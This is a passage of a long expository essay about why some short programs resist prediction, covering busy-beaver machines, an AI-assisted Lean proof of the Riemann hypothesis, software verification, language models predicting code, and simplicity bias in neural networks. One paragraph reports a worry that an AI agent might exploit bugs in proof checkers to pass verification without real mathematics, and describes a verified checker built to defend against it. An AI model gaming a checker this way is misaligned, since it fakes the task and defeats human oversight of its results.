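It would also be hard to show that ZF can't settle a halting question. If a machine halts, ZF can prove it by listing the steps. So a proof that ZF can't settle whether Antihydra halts would also prove that Antihydra never halts. Nobody has given such a proof. The question may be independent of ZF, or ZF may settle it with a proof that nobody has found yet.

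Somebody who came across only the table of the 215-state machine would see 430 entries with no names or comments. The table amounts to about 4,200 bits, roughly the length of a short paragraph of text. We understand the machine because its makers explained it, and probably nobody could recover that explanation from the table alone.

### Patterns that nobody can rule out

People often understand something by finding a shorter description of it. Once somebody notices the pattern in a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, one line of code can replace them. If nobody finds a pattern in other data, we might want a proof that there isn't one. In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that such a proof is almost never possible.

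A string of bits is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it, with program length also measured in bits. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only $2^n-1$ programs with fewer than $n$ bits, so at least one string of every length is incompressible. Most other strings are nearly incompressible, since fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. The following program uses a helper function that returns a string `s` if the proof it is given concludes that `s` is incompressible, and an empty string otherwise.

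```python
def patternless():
    for proof in all_zf_proofs():
        s = proved_incompressible(proof)
        if len(s) > 1_000_000:
            return s
```

A program like this needs far fewer than a million bits, even with everything required to check proofs. If it ever found a proof that some string of more than a million bits is incompressible, it would print that string, so the string would be compressible after all. ZF could verify the run and prove this too, so ZF would be inconsistent. A consistent ZF therefore can't prove that any particular string of more than a million bits is incompressible. Only finitely many strings have a million bits or fewer, so ZF can prove only finitely many statements of the form "this string has no shorter description". A stronger theory also has a limit, though it may be higher.

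The same argument works for programs and what they do. ZF can't prove that no program shorter than a codebase of several million lines does the same job. If someone wrongly thinks the code could be much simpler, nobody will be able to prove that it can't.

### Programs that encode famous problems

Most of the short programs that people find hard to predict are not known to be beyond any theory. Some are simply famous open problems written as code. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested, in effect, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This program halts only if he was wrong:

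```python
def goldbach():
    n = 4
    while any(is_prime(p) and is_prime(n - p) for p in range(2, n)):
        n = n + 2
    return n
```

Yedidia's Turing machine version had 4,888 states. Somebody later claimed one with 27, but it had no published proof of correctness when *On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)* (Stérin and Woods, 2021) described it. Stérin and Woods's own machine has 15 states and tests Paul Erdős's 1979 conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 contains at least one digit 2 when written in base 3, which uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. The powers 1, 4 and 256 contain no 2, as they are written 1, 11 and 100111 in base 3.

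The machine computes each new power of 2 by doubling the previous one, digit by digit from the right. As it moves along, it only has to keep track of whether it is carrying a 1.

| Digit read | If not carrying | If carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 0, carry nothing | write 1, carry nothing |
| 1 | write 2, carry nothing | write 0, carry 1 |
| 2 | write 1, carry 1 | write 2, carry 1 |

For example, 64 is 2101 in base 3, and these rules turn it into 11202, which is 128. One version of the machine uses four symbols. Two of its states double the number, one looks for a digit 2, one returns to the start of the number, and one counts the powers that have no 2 and halts if it finds a fourth. The 15-state machine simulates this version using only two symbols, and Stérin and Woods proved that both work.

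There is a heuristic argument that neither ever halts. A large power $2^n$ has about $0.63n$ digits in base 3. If each digit were equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the chance that none was a 2 would be about $(2/3)^{0.63n}$, and the chance of this happening for even one $n$ above 1,000 would be less than 1 in $10^{100}$. As with Antihydra, this is strong evidence but not a proof. Stérin and Woods also show that checking every $n$ up to BB(15) would settle the question, which makes the problem finite but no easier.

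The number of states means something different for these machines than for the ones that search ZF. Aaronson points out that if somebody proves Goldbach's conjecture, a one-state machine that loops forever will be equivalent to the Goldbach machine, because neither will ever halt. The 4,888 or 27 states measure how hard the question is to express, given what people know now. But the smallest number of states for which ZF cannot settle whether some machine halts is fixed, whatever anybody discovers.

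### The Riemann hypothesis

Aaronson's remark now applies to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals 0). These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. They are complex numbers, with a real part and an imaginary part, and the hypothesis is that all of them, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of 1/2. This is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers that a program can test case by case. Yedidia built a machine that does this with 5,372 states. A later machine with 744 states held the record long before DeepMind's, though in 2021 it too had no published proof of correctness.

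Running these machines was never a promising way to learn the answer, because Yedidia's method makes them small but slow. When he used it to test whether all square numbers are less than 5, the machine ran for over an hour before it reached 9, the first counterexample.

The answer came from Alpöge's proof, about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matches that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof.

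One of the checkers was only weeks old. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false result. That proof assumes set theory. Some assumption from outside Lean's logic is unavoidable, because a proof that the checker accepts nothing false implies that Lean's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent logic like Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

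Every step has passed several checks, but nobody understands the whole proof. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, and that he had "little mastery of automorphic forms on higher rank groups", a subject the argument relies on. He released no paper because he expected the proof to become much simpler and thought it wrong to post something huge and unreadable. He wrote in a footnote that he had "hit 250,000+ pages", which many people took as the length of the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later said the figure was a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which would take 30 years of full-time reading at an hour a page.

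### Making the proof readable

Mathematicians had some practice at this by November. OpenAI's October release included a long-sought proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These would have been zeros of functions related to the zeta function, with real parts very far from 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes simpler versions of the proof that appeared within weeks. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an especially elegant one by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, got it down to three pages while looking for more elementary methods. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the main ideas, fills in the details himself and asks questions when he gets stuck. Naur's group B similarly had to learn about its compiler by asking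 the people who wrote it.

The Riemann proof was much harder to shrink. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article on a Chinese news site, that only one of the files contained comments and that the final argument took up 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers used software to delete everything the final theorems didn't depend on, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and their trimmed version never compiled.

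Rewriting worked far better than deleting. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. At 200 lines an hour, reading the shorter proof would take under ten weeks, compared with more than 40 years for the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed all his checks. Nearly all of the original's length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude wrote it, rather than from what the theorem required.

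But 76,000 lines of Lean don't explain the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and describes its overall shape. One part, which contains nearly all the difficulty, shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit throughout long ranges. Another shows that a zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would push such a sum over the limit, so no such zeros exist. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with a real part less than 1/2.

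People can follow the rest without knowing how that part works, much as a programmer can use `max` without reading its code. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide, which he wrote with several AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. It too leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved, so anyone who wants the complete argument still has to get that part from the Lean code.

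## Why is ordinary software rarely like the hard short programs?

A payroll system could contain `antihydra`. The program consists of a loop, an if-statement and a little arithmetic on whole numbers, as does much of the code that people run every day. But when programmers can't predict what a function will do, the reason is usually a mistake or a fact about the rest of the system that nobody had told them, and seldom an open problem in mathematics.

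### Authors who expect their programs to work

Ordinary software is rarely like the hard short programs partly because programmers choose methods they have reason to think will work. Somebody writes `largest` because they need the largest number in a list, and chooses each line to help get it. They usually end up with an argument that the function works, even if it is only "the loop looks at every number and keeps the best". Someone who needed a result from `meet` could not have such an argument, so they would look for another method.

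In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra wanted to turn this habit into a discipline. He urged programmers to confine themselves to "intellectually manageable programs". Every loop should come with a proof that it ends and a statement of what stays true on every pass, such as "`best` is the largest number examined so far". He also wanted programmers to work out what a convincing proof would look like before writing a program to fit it. He thought they would give up little by working this way, because every problem that a computer can solve has manageable solutions. He suspected that, with good abstractions, the effort of understanding a program need only grow in proportion to its length.

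Dijkstra predicted that large systems would be "virtually free of bugs" well before the end of the 1970s. In 2006, Wordyard called this "still nowhere in sight". Most programmers never adopted the proofs. In *Programming methodologies, their objectives and their nature*, Dijkstra recalls presenting them at a large software house. The managers preferred customers to depend on buggy, badly documented products that needed a maintenance contract, and the programmers felt he was "tampering with the magic of their craft".

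In practice, selection works through informal reasoning, tests and complaints from users, and the programmer's argument that the code works may be wrong. Tim Peters devised the sorting method Timsort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that Java's version never crashes. They found that it relied on a false assumption, and built a list of about 67 million items that made it fail. They then repaired the function and proved that the new version was safe, so a correct argument could be found even though the original one was wrong.

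Selection can't be the whole explanation, because hard programs are also rare among programs that nobody chose. Of the 181 million five-state machines that the busy beaver group examined, the deciders together settled all but 13. Among some 33 billion six-state machines, about one in 25 million is still undecided. But most of these machines do something trivial, such as repeating a short pattern forever. We can conclude from these counts that small programs are usually easy, but we can infer little about programs as elaborate as a web browser.

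### Loops that have to end

Most loops in ordinary code go through something finite, such as the letters in a name or the orders a shop received today. A Python `for` loop over a list of 500 items stops after 500 passes, unless something adds to the list during the loop. In `meet` and `antihydra`, the number of passes depends on arithmetic done inside the loop, which makes it much harder to tell whether the loop ends.

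Some programmers have to prove that their loops end. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed ten rules for safety-critical code in the programming language C. One requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its number of passes, which a tool must be able to prove without running the program. A loop whose limit can't be proved this way breaks the rule, even if it would stop. Loops meant to run forever, such as the one that shares a processor among programs, instead need a proof that they never end. Another rule bans functions that call themselves, such as `permanent`. Programmers also have to rewrite any code that an analyser can't interpret correctly, even if the code is correct.

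`meet` could follow these rules by stopping with an error if the two numbers are still unequal after a million passes. It would then always halt, and the rest of the program would no longer depend on whether the numbers ever become equal. Ordinary software often uses time limits in the same way. A browser stops waiting for a server's reply after a while, so it can continue even if the reply never comes.

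A limit on every loop guarantees that a program halts, but not that it halts soon:

```python
def tower():
    n = 2
    for i in range(4):
        for j in range(n):
            n = n * 2
    return n
```

Python fixes the number of passes before each loop starts, so this function must halt. The inner loop makes 2 passes the first time, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth time it must make $2^{2059}$, a number with 620 digits. Limiting the number of passes doesn't make the result easy to predict either. The hash function SHA-256 makes exactly 64 passes for each block of input, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

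### Familiar patterns

Programmers also write much the same code again and again. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured this with a method from the study of human language. A language model gives each token (a word, name or symbol) a probability based on the tokens before it. The less likely a token is, the greater its surprisal, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3. As *Do People Prefer “Natural” code?* (2019) explains, researchers average the surprisal over text outside the training data to get the cross-entropy:

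$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_i\mid \text{the tokens before } t_i).$$

A cross-entropy of 8 bits per token means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 256 equally likely ones, while 4 bits corresponds to guessing among 16. Hindle and colleagues measured English and Java using simple models that count how often short sequences of tokens occur. English came to a little under 8 bits per token, and Java to no more than about half that.

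Neural networks have since made better predictions, and Java is more predictable than English for them too. But some of the repetition is only punctuation and keywords. When researchers left these out, code in seven programming languages was less repetitive than earlier work had suggested. Programmers still use common libraries in very regular ways. Code that opens a file, for example, looks much the same in any project. Unusual code may also be a sign of a bug. *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code* examines about 7,139 bug fixes from ten Java projects, and reports that faulty lines tend to have higher surprisal and that fixing them tends to lower it.

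Regular text doesn't imply predictable behaviour, though. Every line of `antihydra` resembles lines in thousands of other programs, and a language model could predict most of its text. Familiar patterns help mainly because readers already know arguments for how they behave. Somebody who recognises the loop in `largest`, for example, knows why it ends and what it returns. Nobody knows such an argument for `antihydra`.

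### What tools can settle without running the code

No tool can determine for every program whether it halts, but tools can do well on the programs that people give them. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the latest results of a yearly competition. In one category, tools had up to 15 minutes of processor time to determine whether a C program halts on every input. The winner, PROTON, solved 1,780 of the 2,146 tasks, or 83%. It also gave the right answer on another 162, but no independent checker could confirm its evidence. It wrongly reported that one program might run forever, and never wrongly certified that a program halts. The scoring encourages this caution, because a correct claim that a program halts earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and an answer of "unknown" loses none.

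Results are worse on code from real systems. The top-ranked tool in that category, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of 4,394 tasks, which cover several properties besides halting. The detailed scores from SV-COMP (2026) vary greatly:

| Code | Question | Best score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux device drivers | Does it always halt? | 201 | 257 |
| uthash, a small library for storing data in tables | Does it always halt? | 54 | 64 |
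| BusyBox, a collection of command-line programs | Can a number get too large for its space? | 14 | 100 |
| A module that isolates virtual machines on Intel processors | Can the program reach a forbidden point? | 71 | 1,014 |
| Huawei's examples of programs that do several things at once | Several properties | 71 | 123 |

These low scores don't show that the code is like `antihydra`. The difficulty must lie partly in the tools, because one tool can easily handle code on which another fails. UAutomizer got the 201 points on device drivers, where PROTON got only 37, while on uthash PROTON got the 54 points and UAutomizer got none.

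Many of these tools translate questions about code into yes-or-no choices. A 32-bit number becomes 32 choices, one for each bit, and each operation in the program becomes a set of conditions on them. The tool then adds the condition that a particular error occurs, such as a division by zero. A program called a SAT solver ("SAT" is short for "satisfiability") looks for a combination of choices that satisfies all the conditions. If none exists, no input can cause that error.

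A SAT solver uses failed guesses to narrow its search. Suppose the conditions are "a or b", "if a, then c" and "if a, then not c". If the solver tries making *a* true, the second condition makes *c* true and the third makes it false. The solver therefore records that *a* must be false and never tries making it true again. The first condition then requires *b* to be true. In a large problem, one recorded fact like this can rule out a huge number of combinations.

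A million yes-or-no choices can be combined in about $10^{301{,}030}$ ways, and no known method is fast on every problem of this kind. Yet SAT solvers routinely settle problems with millions of choices that come from checking chips and software. The same solvers can fail on randomly generated problems with only several hundred choices. They also struggle with some problems that people find easy. A person can tell by counting that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes. Written as conditions, this problem has 420 choices, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the kind of reasoning most solvers rely on needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

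Researchers don't fully understand why industrial problems are so much easier. One likely reason is that engineers build systems from parts that interact weakly, so the choices form groups with few conditions connecting them. If so, the practices that help people read code, such as information hiding, also help the solvers.

### How well language models predict what code does

Language models can also predict a program's behaviour from its text. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs when it answered directly and 81% when it first wrote out its reasoning. One function it got wrong removes any letters "a" from the end of a text, then any letters "e". Given "xxxxaaee", the function returns "xxxxaa", because the text doesn't end in "a" when the first step runs, but GPT-4 answered "xxxx".

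*CodeGlance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both short functions and code that uses popular libraries. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time on the short functions and 73% on the library code. On a smaller set in which the library functions had unfamiliar names, it scored 56%. Accuracy depended more consistently on how many lines a program executes than on how long its text is, as we would expect if the models mostly trace programs step by step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are well below what current models can do.

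*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger language models on the termination tasks from the 2025 competition. It collected ten answers for each program and counted any disagreement as "unknown". Under the competition's scoring, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON. The tasks are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

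For each program that might run forever, the models also had to describe an endless path through the code in a form a checker could verify. GPT-5 succeeded for only 41% of the non-halting programs it identified correctly. Nearly all its failures were errors in the content of the descriptions, since it made no formatting errors. A verdict that is usually right is useful to a programmer, but without a valid reason it provides less understanding than a proof would. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer.

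### Proving a whole program correct

The most demanding test is to prove that an entire program does what its specification requires, because the proof must cover the awkward parts too. By 2009, two well-known projects had done this for substantial programs, seL4 for an operating system kernel and CompCert for a C compiler.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | about 8,700 lines of C | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
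| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 5 |
| Work | about 20 person-years | about 3 person-years |

The seL4 figure includes about nine years spent on general methods and tools. Testing and use had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. The team also made 54 changes just to make the code easier to prove correct, which is another example of selection. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers after testing them with random programs. But they found no wrong translations in the parts of CompCert covered by its proof, even after six years of processor time.

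At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, verifying the 31.4 million lines of code in the Linux kernel would take about 72,000 person-years. AI systems have made such estimates obsolete, because the length of a proof no longer indicates much about how much work people did. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues reported that language models' success rate at completing proofs in Dafny, a language designed for verification, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he wrote with Claude in November 2026, was about 85 times as long as the seL4 proof, but a rewrite five days later was shorter than the seL4 proof.

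However, software seldom comes with a specification as precise as the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had already vetted. seL4's main specification is about 4,900 lines long, more than half as long as the code, and somebody has to judge whether it describes what users need. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. A proof about Ariane 5's navigation software would have had to assume a limit on the rocket's horizontal speed. Writing that limit down might have saved the rocket, but only if somebody had compared it with the new flight path.

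### Hard programs inside ordinary software

Some ordinary programs contain parts that are hard to predict, often by design. For example, websites store hashes of passwords because nobody can easily work backwards from a hash to the password. The programmer has a good argument for using SHA-256, but it depends on the output being unpredictable.

Simulations can be unpredictable because small differences grow. These two lines are the same formula in algebra:

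```python
x = 4 * x * (1 - x)
x = 4 * x - 4 * x * x
```

If we start both versions at 0.3 and repeat them, their results soon differ in about the sixteenth digit, because the computer rounds at different points. The difference roughly doubles with each repetition, so after about 50 or 60 repetitions the results are unrelated. Weather forecasting programs have the same difficulty. The people who write them understand every equation, but they run the program because they don't know what the weather will be. Less detailed questions can still be easy to answer. For example, with exact arithmetic, the long-run average of $x$ is a half for almost every starting value.

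Concurrent programs, which do several things at once, are hard because the order of events can vary. If two parts of a program each read a counter, add 1 and write it back, the counter should rise by 2, but it rises by only 1 if both read it before either writes. Two sequences of ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion. In the main competition, the best tool for concurrent programs solved 2,513 of 3,124 tasks but gave four wrong answers. Sultan and colleagues found that language models' mistakes were also concentrated in concurrent programs. This difficulty comes mostly from the number of cases, and programmers can reduce it by limiting what the parts share.

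Interpreters are programs that run other programs. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, and Python can run `antihydra`. A person could understand every line of an interpreter and prove that it carries out each instruction correctly. But predicting whether a browser will finish loading any given page would still require solving the halting problem, because the page could contain any program. Browser makers run pages separately from one another and offer to stop one that isn't responding, rather than trying to predict which pages will finish.

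### Is "usually" only an impression?

Ordinary software may seem easy only because nobody reports the hard cases. Each task in the competition, for example, includes the expected answer, so a program can be included only if somebody already thinks they know whether it halts. This excludes anything like `meet`. Gu and colleagues kept only functions that a good programmer could work out in a minute or so, and Wang and colleagues discarded problems with complicated arithmetic. Developers who give up on understanding a function also rarely publish the fact.

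The full proofs of seL4 and CompCert are better evidence, because the teams had to deal with every function the proofs cover. But the teams wrote or changed the code with proof in mind, and a typical company's code might be much harder to prove correct.

How hard a program is to understand also depends on what somebody wants to know about it. In 1959 Donald Shell published a sorting method that compares items a certain distance apart, then repeats this with smaller distances until it compares neighbours. Shellsort is easy to prove correct, because the last round would sort the list on its own. But for decades nobody could derive its average running time for the distances programmers use, which they had chosen partly by experiment. Similarly, a small program can check a SAT solver's answers, but engineers often can't predict whether a new problem will take a second or a century. Programmers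 can live with not knowing this by measuring the speed and setting a time limit, so ordinary software may contain many more open problems about speed than about results.

A fairer test would take functions at random from many codebases, ask AI systems to prove that each one halts, and publish the failures. Researchers could then check whether each failure came from an unclear specification, dependence on too much other code, or an unsolved problem. AI has made such a survey practical. Present evidence suggests that most ordinary functions halt for reasons somebody could explain. Ordinary codebases can still contain hard programs, since many include a hash function or an interpreter.

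## Are trained neural networks like ordinary software or like the hard short programs?

Programmers usually choose methods they have some reason to trust, which helps explain why ordinary code is seldom as hard to predict as `antihydra`. Training, by contrast, sets a neural network's weights by keeping whatever changes reduce the error, whether or not anyone could explain why they help. So we can't assume that a trained network resembles ordinary software, and have to look at what networks compute and what training tends to produce.

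### One pass always ends

A large network, like the nine-weight network that finds the larger of two numbers, does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token in one pass through its layers. The number of operations depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, so we know in advance roughly how long a pass will take.

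To produce more than one token, the surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It normally stops when the network produces a special end marker. Without any other limit, whether the run ever stops is a halting question. If the network's input is limited to a fixed length and the software always picks the token with the highest score, a run that never stops must eventually repeat itself, like any program with limited memory. If the model can also run programs and store unlimited notes, the halting problem applies in full, because someone could ask it to run `antihydra`.

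A network that performs a fixed number of operations can still be hard to understand, because it can compute SHA-256. Let $r$ be the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1. Then $r(a+b-1)$ is 1 only if both are 1, and $r(a-b)+r(b-a)$ is 1 only if they differ. A programmer could build a network for SHA-256 out of units like these, and nobody would know how to reverse it. People can also design networks to resist inspection, and *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) proposes a family of them as candidate hash functions. So some networks are as hard as any hash function, but somebody has to choose their weights, and training might never find those weights.

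### What small steps cannot find

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. It works only if a small step toward the answer measurably reduces the error, which isn't the case for some functions.

A parity function is like a light connected to a panel of 30 switches that is on when an odd number of certain switches are on. We don't know which switches count. If the light depends on switches 1, 2 and 3, and we guess that it depends on 1 and 2, our prediction is right whenever switch 3 is off and wrong whenever it is on, so over random settings we are right half the time. There are about a billion possible sets of switches, and every set except the correct one scores exactly half, so a nearly correct guess does no better than a very bad one.

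*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a modest network can represent any parity perfectly, yet gradient descent can't learn parities efficiently. A parity is a rule such as whether an odd number of switches are on, counting only certain ones out of 30. The difficulty follows from a theorem by the computer scientist Michael Kearns about every method that learns only from averages over the data. Training usually uses small batches of examples instead of the whole dataset, and the theorem then applies only under limits on batch size and arithmetic precision. Somebody who knows algebra can usually work out which switches count after a little more than 30 observations, because each observation gives an equation about them.

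Parities are easier to learn if few of the inputs matter. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks need at least about $d^{k-1}$ training steps to learn a parity of $k$ bits hidden among $d$. With 100 inputs, that is 10,000 steps for three bits and $10^{18}$ for ten. Revealing one of three bits helps a lot because it leaves a parity of only two. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews research that traces the difficulty to the lack of simpler patterns to build on. If one bit were useful alone and a second improved the prediction, the network could learn them one at a time.

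Training reduces a network's error by making small changes to its weights, so it can get stuck where no small change helps, even though better weights exist farther away. Furman and colleagues studied a simplified kind of network that can represent parities, and proved that it has no such places, provided the weights are no larger than they need to be. Training can still be difficult where small changes barely affect the error. Halfway through learning a parity of 30 bits, moving the weights by 0.1 can reduce the error by no more than something like $0.1^{15}$, which is far too little to guide training.

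Cryptography gives a stronger result, which applies to every efficient learning method. Anyone can encrypt messages with a public-key cipher, so anyone can produce as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like. A program that could learn to decrypt from these pairs would break the cipher. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys many results of this type. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), even some networks with only two layers compute functions that no method can learn efficiently, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard. Networks can still learn practical tasks, but they would fail on some data.

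Training is therefore very unlikely to learn a hash function by accident, since a network that got half of SHA-256 right would probably score no better than one that got none of it right. But these theorems are about functions that training fails to learn, so they don't establish that people can understand the ones it does learn.

### A preference for simple functions

Suppose we give a network random weights and look at which function it computes. If we do this many times, functions with short descriptions come up far more often than others. This is simplicity bias. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, expressed it as a limit on the probability of a function $f$:

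$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

Here $K(f)$ is an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit.

Their main experiment used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They tried up to ten billion random sets of weights. Some functions came up again and again, although there would almost certainly have been no repeats if every function had been equally likely. The common functions were all easy to compress. They estimated from the pattern of frequencies that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude.

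*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this bias affects how well networks learn. The researchers trained two versions of a network on the right answers for 64 of the 128 combinations, then tested each on the other 64. One version started with much more widely spread weights, which weakened its bias. About $1.8\times10^{19}$ functions fit the first 64 answers, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The version with the stronger bias predicted simple functions much better, but both did poorly on complex ones.

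The weakened version still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This preference for simplicity wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description. Unless the probability of each function falls about as quickly, the complex functions are together more likely than the simple ones.

Theorists have since proposed several explanations. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) considers logic functions stacked in layers. Of the 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs, two ignore the inputs and always give the same answer, so a function picked at random has a 12.5% chance of being one of them. If three layers of random functions feed into it, the chance that the whole stack ignores its inputs rises to 62%. Layers can therefore favour simple results without any training, but Fink measures simplicity only by how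 many combinations of inputs give the answer "yes". By that measure, copying the first input is as complex as checking whether the two inputs differ.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, made up of a rule plus corrections for the rule's mistakes. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits and is wrong about 10% of the time, while another takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the first rule takes about 0.47 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the first rule still gives the shorter description, at 569 bits including corrections, but beyond about 1,900 examples the second rule does. In the paper's tests, networks switched from simple shortcuts to more complex rules in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

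Some of the bias may come from how a network is built, and some from gradient descent. To separate them, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared ordinary training with picking weights at random until they fit all the training examples. Random picking would take far too long to run directly, so the paper used a technique from physics to estimate how many settings of the weights would reach each level of accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. With enough data, then, the network's structure may account for most of the bias, though 600 images is very few.

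*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns that nobody has proved that a simpler network makes better predictions on new data. A simple network could also be hard to understand, since very difficult programs, such as Antihydra, can have short descriptions. However, both experiments measured complexity with a compression method that looks for repeated patterns, which would not classify the rows of Rule 30 as simple. The evidence therefore points to a bias towards regular patterns, which is more reassuring than a bias towards short programs of every kind.

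A preference for simplicity also doesn't keep a network small enough to read. Marty and colleagues argue that more data justifies more complexity, and developers train large language models on trillions of words.

### A network that people have explained

The best-known example of an explained network adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 plus 7 is 3, because we subtract 12 when the total reaches 12 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to do the same with 113 in place of 12. The network had about 227,000 weights and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all of the remaining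 sums right too.

The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 and 7 would become 240 and 210 degrees.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| 7 | 210° | −0.866 | −0.5 |

It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

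$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y=0.433-0.433=0$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y=0.75+0.25=1$$

An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate $c$ by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.866 and 9 scores −1.

On a circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore uses five circles at once, and goes round them at different speeds. Its scores are close to those of this function:

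```python
from math import cos, pi

def score(a, b, c):
    return sum(cos(2*pi*k*(a + b - c)/113) for k in [14, 35, 41, 42, 52])
```

For the correct answer, all five cosines are 1 and the score is 5. No other number scores more than 2.6. (The real network gives some of the five more weight than others.)

Cosines of this form account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies raised the error sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons, the units in the network's main layer, with simple formulas based on one frequency each. The error rose by only 3%, and the network answered as many sums correctly as before. The other 79 neurons didn't fit the formulas as well, so even this explanation is not quite complete.

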